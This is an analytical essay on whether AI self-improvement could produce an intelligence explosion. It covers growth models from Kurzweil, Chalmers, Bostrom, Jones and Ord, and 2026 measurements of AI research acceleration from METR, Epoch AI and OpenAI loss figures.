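In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Roodman, who didn't believe output could become infinite, took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run. He noted that once a model includes natural resources, growth can end in collapse as well as explosion.

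Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objected the same year that figures for output before about 1500 are mostly guesswork and can't show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a series of jumps like Hanson's. The figures for recent decades are good, and they show no acceleration. The world economy grew about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has grown about 3 percent a year since the turn of the century.

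Someone can accept this and still expect explosive growth. AI could restore Kremer's feedback loop if companies used the extra income to run more AI systems that produce new ideas. But that would be an argument about AI, and the long-run curve adds little to it beyond showing that such a loop once existed.

### Nordhaus's tests

In a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to cause an economic singularity. He reasoned that cheaper computing can speed up growth without limit only if it can easily replace other things. If firms can replace workers with computers, capital can do more and more of the work, and capital can grow much faster than the labor force. If they can't, growth depends on whatever remains scarce, however cheap computing becomes. If computers can replace workers, several changes should appear in economic statistics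 well before the singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | no |
| Productivity growth speeds up | no |
| Capital grows faster than output | no |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | yes, slowly |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | yes, slowly |

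Even the two positive trends were weak signs. When he extended them, they took roughly a century to reach the levels that his model associates with a singularity. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

These tests seem better designed than most arguments on either side, because Nordhaus worked out in advance what an approaching explosion would look like. But his data predate the current generation of AI. Spreadsheets and websites couldn't replace many workers, so we can infer little from them about machines that can. The tests would be worth repeating every year.

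### Computing since 2001

Moore's law has lasted longer than Kurzweil expected. He wrote that it would end no later than 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, had 80 billion. That is almost exactly one doubling every two years, although the H100 chip is nearly four times as large.

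Smaller transistors no longer bring all the benefits they once did. In Kurzweil's account, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip also made the circuits twice as fast. These speed gains stopped in the mid-2000s, when faster chips began to overheat. Since then, most of the gains have come from chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, and from less precise arithmetic. Kurzweil's prediction that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits is partly right. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but processors are still mostly flat.

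Kurzweil's formula makes it possible to check the price of computing more exactly. He fitted the twentieth-century data with

S = 10^(6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2025 this gives about 5 × 10¹⁶. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, or 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is 500 times less than the formula predicts. Kurzweil had assumed very simple calculations, so it may be fairer to use Nvidia's highest figure for the card, which is for 4-bit arithmetic. The shortfall is then about thirtyfold.

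Because the curve is so steep, these large factors correspond to short delays. The card delivered in 2025 what the formula had predicted for between 2017 and 2021, which is quite good for a forecast made a quarter of a century ago. But the delay is growing. The formula now has speed per dollar doubling in less than 11 months, whereas Epoch AI found in 2022 that it doubled about every two and a half years for graphics chips. Computing has kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate is no longer rising.

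Kurzweil used the second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself increases, to defend his predicted dates. He argued that if the brain turned out to be a thousand times more complex than he thought, machines would match it only nine years later. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so if each doubling took two and a half years, the delay would be 25 years.

### Kurzweil's other predictions

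The 2001 essay contains many dated predictions besides the one about Moore's law.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers match the brain's computing power (by his estimate, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second) by 2010 | about two years late |
| Glasses and contact lenses provide full visual virtual reality by 2010 | wrong |
| Computers read and understand documents by about 2020 | roughly right |
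| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain around 2023 | late |
| The growth rate of the economy doubles every decade | wrong |
| Scientists can map every connection in a human brain by the 2020s | very unlikely by 2030 |
| Blood-cell-sized robots scan the brain from inside by around 2030 | very unlikely |

The prediction about the economy is the most direct test of a *general* law, and it failed. Kurzweil noted that US growth had recently exceeded 5 percent a year. If that rate had doubled every decade, it would have reached 10 percent by 2010 and 20 percent by 2020. Growth has averaged about 2 percent since he wrote. Brain mapping has advanced, but from a low base. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

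In 2010, Kurzweil judged 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. But when Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book, they rated somewhat under half of those for 2009 as true, and about a quarter of those for 2019. Many of the failed predictions were about how quickly people would adopt a technology, while many of the successful ones were about what computers would be able to do.

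Kurzweil's most important prediction, human-level AI by 2029, could still come true. To his credit, it looks far more reasonable now than it did in 2005, when many researchers considered it absurd. However, he expected engineers to copy the design of the brain and run it on ever cheaper hardware, whereas developers trained neural networks on human writing. Computing power per dollar also grew more slowly than he expected, and developers made up for this by spending far more on chips than he had assumed. That spending depends on investors, who can stop paying, so no law of nature guarantees that it will continue.

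### Trends without mechanisms

A long trend is good evidence about the near future, even if nobody can explain it. Von Foerster's formula predicted well for three decades with almost no theory behind it, and people who expected in 2001 that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper were right.

But a forecast of the near future can still be a large extrapolation when growth is this fast, so it makes more sense to measure it in doublings than in years. The 1960 paper defended its forecast as extending two thousand years of data by only 4 percent. That was true in calendar time, but over those few decades the formula went from three billion people to infinity. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 extended his century of data by less than a quarter, but it needed about half as many further doublings as computing had gone through since 1900.

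A mechanism identifies the conditions a trend depends on, which a longer run of data can't do. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates only while better technology leads to more people. Someone who knew this could have predicted from birth rates in the 1960s that the acceleration would end, rather than waiting until the 1990s for the curve to show it. Kurzweil's law depends on better computers helping engineers design the next ones, on spending continuing to rise, and on a new paradigm being ready when the old one reaches its limits. We can check each of these conditions for a particular technology, and it is hard to see what the general law adds after that.

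The claim that machines will soon surpass us does not depend on a general law of acceleration. It requires only that trends in AI continue until machines reach the human level, which takes few further doublings if they are already close. For machine intelligence to explode, Thorstad points out, today's fast growth would have to continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. No trend observed so far extends into that range.

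## When self-improvement would make progress explosive

Even without a general law of acceleration, AI might speed up its own progress. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many writers who quote the passage leave out this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

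Chalmers fills in a step that Good skipped. If people designed the machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. It can design a machine more intelligent than that, and therefore more intelligent than itself. By similar reasoning, its successor can do the same. Each machine is then more intelligent than the last, but if the gains keep shrinking, later machines may never be much more intelligent than the first.

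Chalmers therefore required a minimum gain. He used AI₁ for the first machine more intelligent than any human and AI₀ for its creator, and took the difference in their intelligence as the standard step. His argument then works by mathematical induction, with each step leading to the next.

1. There is an AI₁.
2. If there are no defeaters, each machine in the series will create one that is at least a standard step more intelligent than itself.
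3. Enough steps of this size add up to superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

Premise 3 holds if the step is a ratio, such as 10 percent, and superintelligence is a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. Premise 2 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that when intelligence increases, the ability to design intelligent systems increases at least proportionately.

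The thesis only has to hold for one type of system over a limited number of rounds, such as the 49 that produce a hundredfold rise at 10 percent a round. In principle, the series could also start with a machine that is less intelligent than people but able to improve itself.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't better designers. Or the series might get stuck at a local maximum. Chalmers considered this unlikely because there are so many ways to vary a design, and because a designer who sees a promising but very different design can jump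 straight to it.

The proportionality thesis covers the size of the gains, not how long they take. To conclude that superintelligence would follow *soon* after AI₁, Chalmers also assumed that these machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers gives little direct evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10 percent increase in abilities related to intelligence to produce breakthroughs that raise the next generation's abilities by much more than 10 percent. His example is Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. In Chalmers's view, Turing was only somewhat better at designing things than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important.

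One of Thorstad's two objections is that the example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still doubt that they would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad's other objection is that the example switches between intelligence and the ability to design. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability, since his argument works for any capacity that amplifies itself. But then Turing's machines would have to be good designers too, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. It also isn't clear that Turing's advantage in design ability was small, since what he designed is evidence that it was large.

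Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis without much support, though they don't refute it. (Thorstad has five further reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast, including that good ideas get harder to find.)

The difference between being intelligent and being good at design also matters for current AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, distinguishes an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the system. A company might use the same improver to produce a better model every few months. This improvement would become recursive only if the better models also led to a better improver.

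### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple way to think about the speed of self-improvement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The equation is therefore true by definition, much as speed is distance divided by time. It is useful because it separates how much effort goes in from how hard the next improvement is.

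Suppose machines do all the design work, so that optimization power is proportional to their intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

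Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For example, the first emulation of a human brain might be very hard to make, but engineers could then improve it quickly by simplifying its simulated neurons. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come fast, but he sees no reason to think they would continue to superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from improving emulations.

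### Three kinds of growth from one equation

The growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r combines both effects in the returns exponent r. When A, here the machine's ability on some measure, doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling also has twice as far to go, so it takes 2/2^r, or

2^(1−r)

times as long as the last one. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. At r = 1 it is exponential, and above 1 it is hyperbolic.

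Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so the doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 93 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

| Time needed for | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
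| 2 doublings (4 times the ability) | 26 months | 24 months | 22 months |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| 20 doublings (about 1 million times) | 1,211 months | 240 months | 87 months |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | 93 months |

The slowest and fastest cases are less than four months apart after two doublings, but more than 90 years apart after 20. Anyone estimating r from the first few years of data would need very precise measurements.

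With r = 0.8, progress doesn't explode, but it never stops either. Its percentage growth rate falls over time, yet the level grows in the long run as the fifth power of time and eventually passes any limit. By contrast, gains that halve every round, such as 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, never add up to more than about 21 percent. People call both patterns "diminishing returns", but only the second puts a ceiling on intelligence. The growth equation can't represent such a ceiling for any positive r, so a forecaster who expects one has to add it separately.

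### Where the exponent comes from

Economists who study AI often start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.
- λ accounts for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or are hard to coordinate.
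- β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve 29 percent less percentage growth each time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology has grown exponentially anyway because it allowed the population to grow exponentially.

AI could restore this feedback without any growth in population. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work an AI system does with a given amount of computation, and let C be the computation devoted to research. If AI does all the research, the labor available is L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

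dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. Each doubling also uses up the easier ideas, which cuts percentage growth by a factor of 2^β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the workforce effect is stronger and r is 1.2. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.8.

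Jones's limit of 1 on λ is reasonable for human researchers but may not apply to machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew. Human scientists, by contrast, have to communicate mostly in words.

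But AI researchers need computation for experiments as well as for thinking. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for this with a number α between 0 and 1, which measures how much research depends on labor rather than experiments. If the computation for experiments is fixed, λ·α replaces λ in the formula for r. With α = 0.5, a λ of 0.7 becomes 0.35. If β is 0.5, r then falls from 1.2 to 0.85, and progress is no longer explosive. They also make returns decline with every doubling until software can't improve any further.

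The meaning of "r" varies in this literature. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β in an influential 2025 analysis, while Davidson and Houlden use it for λ·α/β. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether growth would accelerate, but their values otherwise differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the ratio is 1.2, which with their median values for λ and α gives an exponent of only 1.05. Each doubling would then take about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 13 percent if the exponent were 1.2.

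Ord points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. As efficiency rises, the same chips do the work of more researchers, but those researchers don't become more intelligent. He thinks the models may still give a lower limit on what could happen, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Improvement in rounds

AI improves in rounds. Developers train a model and use it to help build its successor, which can help with the next model only once it has been built. The growth equation leaves out this delay and assumes that every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the next one. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether growth can become infinite.

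In the growth equation with r = 2 and k = 1, if A starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one year. If the AI instead improves only once a year, each time adding the square of its current ability, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however large the finite gains are, as long as the generation time can't fall below some minimum, even one second.

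A process can reach infinity only if it fits infinitely many rounds into a finite time. A simplified version of Solomonoff's model does this. Suppose AI systems design the computers they run on, and computer speed doubles after every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

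Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it doesn't require the designers to become more intelligent. If each round also made them 10 percent more intelligent, both their speed and their intelligence would become infinite after four years.

Solomonoff's own model also accounts for money. It starts with a community of AI systems equal to all human computer scientists and assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years. As the AI community grows, costs fall faster. The date when the model reaches infinity depends on how much people spend on more AI.

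| Yearly spending, as a share of the cost of the starting AI community | Years until infinity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 11.1 |
| 1% | 21.5 |

Spending a hundredth as much makes the infinity take less than five times as long to arrive, because the feedback soon outweighs the initial investment. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

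Ord proves that a process made up of rounds becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions.

1. All the generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for his paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. All the gains add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

For a singularity, the generation time has to approach zero fast enough that the total time is finite, as a variation on the speed explosion by Moravec shows. If the computers of round n are n² times as fast as those of the first round, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These times also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

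The size of the gains matters much less. Gains can shrink from round to round as long as their total has no limit, as when successive rounds add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Gains that keep halving, such as 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, shrink too fast because they compound to only about 21 percent in total.

Ord illustrates how sharp the distinction is with two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Here A becomes infinite after about 100 years.

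But if A starts at 1 in both cases, it reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years in the process without a singularity, and only about 70 after half a century in the process with one. So whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how soon it would change anything.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the growth equation, all growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from using a power of A and isn't true of all faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose the nth doubling takes 12/n months, so that successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. Growth keeps speeding up, and a thousand doublings take only 90 months. But the doubling times have no finite sum, so the quantity never becomes infinite.

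The equation dA/dt = k·A·log A produces growth of roughly this kind. It could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In continuous models, such growth occurs only in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, but it is the normal result when improvement comes in rounds. If each round takes at least some minimum time and the gains rise more than proportionally with ability, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

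Rising growth rates do not show that a singularity is approaching. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, a forecaster using the standard equation might calculate a date when its ability would become infinite. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, its ability would never become infinite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. It can take decades to develop a new technology for printing chips, and months to design a better way of training models. An AI system can take just seconds to revise its own scaffold, the software that organizes how a model uses tools and carries out a task. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so these quick improvements would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same.

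He thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. If each round improves AI by 10 percent, a doubling takes a little over seven rounds.

1. While humans do the research, a round takes six months, and ability doubles every 3.6 years.
2. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential during this phase.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter than, say, one week. Growth is exponential again, but ability now doubles about every seven weeks.
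4. Improvements become harder to find, and growth levels off in an S-curve.

With these made-up generation times, ability would grow a thousandfold in about 17 months during the third phase, even without a singularity.

Growth could level off well below the highest possible intelligence. Ord's list of possible limits includes the available training data and the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. An explosion might also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels.

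Both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process, so nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity by measuring returns over a few years. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for a singularity. He also suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

### Surpassing humans without an explosion

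Machines can become more intelligent than humans even if r is 1 or less. Suppose machines have a tenth of human ability on some measure and their first doubling takes 12 months. They reach the human level after about 34 months if r is 1.2, 40 months if r is 1 and 47 months if r is 0.8. The value of r affects progress much more after that point.

AI might also surpass human intelligence without improving itself. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute, the amount of computation available for AI adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. If these trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold at a steady exponential rate. It is much less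 clear how much more intelligent this would make AI, but even linear progress would close a finite gap with human intelligence if it continued for long enough.

An explosion in software efficiency might not be enough either, because progress could still level off on tasks where a computer can't check the answer.

Ord adds that AI could transform the pace of research just by speeding it up by a constant factor. If AI made research ten times as fast, developers would make a decade of progress every year, but the curve of progress would keep its shape. If a machine more intelligent than any human would otherwise have taken 30 years to develop, it would take three.

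## Whether AI progress is speeding up and AI is the cause

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, so the feedback Good predicted may already be at work. If it is, AI progress should be speeding up. But progress could also speed up for another reason, such as a better training method, and then continue steadily at the new pace. Establishing that an intelligence explosion is under way therefore also requires evidence that AI would keep accelerating research even if companies stopped adding people and chips.

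### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took them between a few seconds and many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

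chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and b = 0.6 would complete 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks.

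The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's later figures, it doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models, which is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, starting in October 2024. Because there are so few leading models to fit, these estimates depend heavily on which ones the forecaster includes and where the new trend begins.

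The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, and their times vary widely, so there are few long tasks to test the best models on. In the title of a November 2026 update, METR described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much real work. The 50 percent success rate used in the measure is too low for many uses.

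A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a proportionally more intelligent model either, since horizons behave somewhat like the time between errors, as Ord warned.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of them into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

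expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Models don't have to take the same tests, because overlapping results link them. If one model beats another on a hard test, and the second beats a third on an easy test, the index can rank all three. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

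The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The exception was WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and this slightly weakens the case that AI is becoming better at AI research in particular.

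Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct attempts. This explanation doesn't involve AI doing research. In 2024, AI agents were still too unreliable to contribute much to research.

Scores on the index are also uncertain. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a range of 151.5 to 158.4 points. Developers may also train models on problems that resemble popular benchmarks, which would raise both the index and the time horizon without an equal gain in general ability. The rescaling objection applies too, because a point on the index has no meaning outside the formula.

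### Pretraining loss in 2026

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right answer a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

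Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures of this kind in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that AI is mostly a matter of training better predictors, and that companies should use perplexity to set shared safety limits. His figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was not in their training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written at METR with the economist Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, OpenAI's models improved more in the following nine months than in the previous three years. The data up to the end of 2025 showed no break. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers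 use more computation, predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computation lowers loss by less than the last.

The evidence for the factor of seven is weak, though. The steep line covers less than a year and only a few models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also says the sample of code is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which the blog considers possible but unlikely.

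A real break could also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had largely failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of human work and then used computing power it already had. The trend before February would then be misleadingly slow. Spreading the recent gains over the two stalled years as well gives a fall in loss of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

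Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

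So capability can rise while loss barely changes, as happened at OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The reverse may be happening now, since OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 but the Epoch index did not. In December METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text, while most benchmarks let it write a long answer, and models differ in how well they use the extra length. A model could therefore get much better at prediction without improving as much on benchmarks.

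### Looking for the cause at Anthropic

Public data can show that progress has sped up, but not why. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is accelerating its own development.

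METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

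METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust, and METR itself was very uncertain about it.

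The blogger nostalgebraist explains the public part of the evidence differently in a comment on the METR findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the leading models are not improving at four times the original rate. Most people attribute OpenAI's acceleration to reasoning models. Anthropic may have had the same acceleration later, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

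METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If a new training method caused it, Anthropic's scores should now rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI's own help caused it, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. A year of data with large measurement errors is too little to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

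Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

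Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration compounds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.

### Whether good ideas run out

Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that self-improvement could sustain fast growth for long. One is that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, and he considers it extraordinary to claim that intelligence will grow quickly through many orders of magnitude. This is fair, but people who expect a few years of accelerating progress are making a much smaller claim, and the evidence from Anthropic is directly relevant to it.

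Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and computing needs energy and money. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that better software gets more out of the same chips. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of about 700. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

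His objection that good ideas get harder to find has more data behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity, the progress per unit of research effort, in several industries. To keep up Moore's law, chip companies needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine, and in the US economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years.

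The eighteenfold drop does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the technology improved much faster than research effort grew. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the technology. Suppose that chips had done all the research themselves and that doubling their density had doubled their research effort. Each doubling would then have led to about five more, and progress would have accelerated, as it would have with any ratio above 1.

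This calculation shows that falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion. It doesn't show that chips could have caused one, since chips can't do research without software, and new chips need new factories. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply a ratio of only about a third, so an explosion driven by general innovation looks much less likely.

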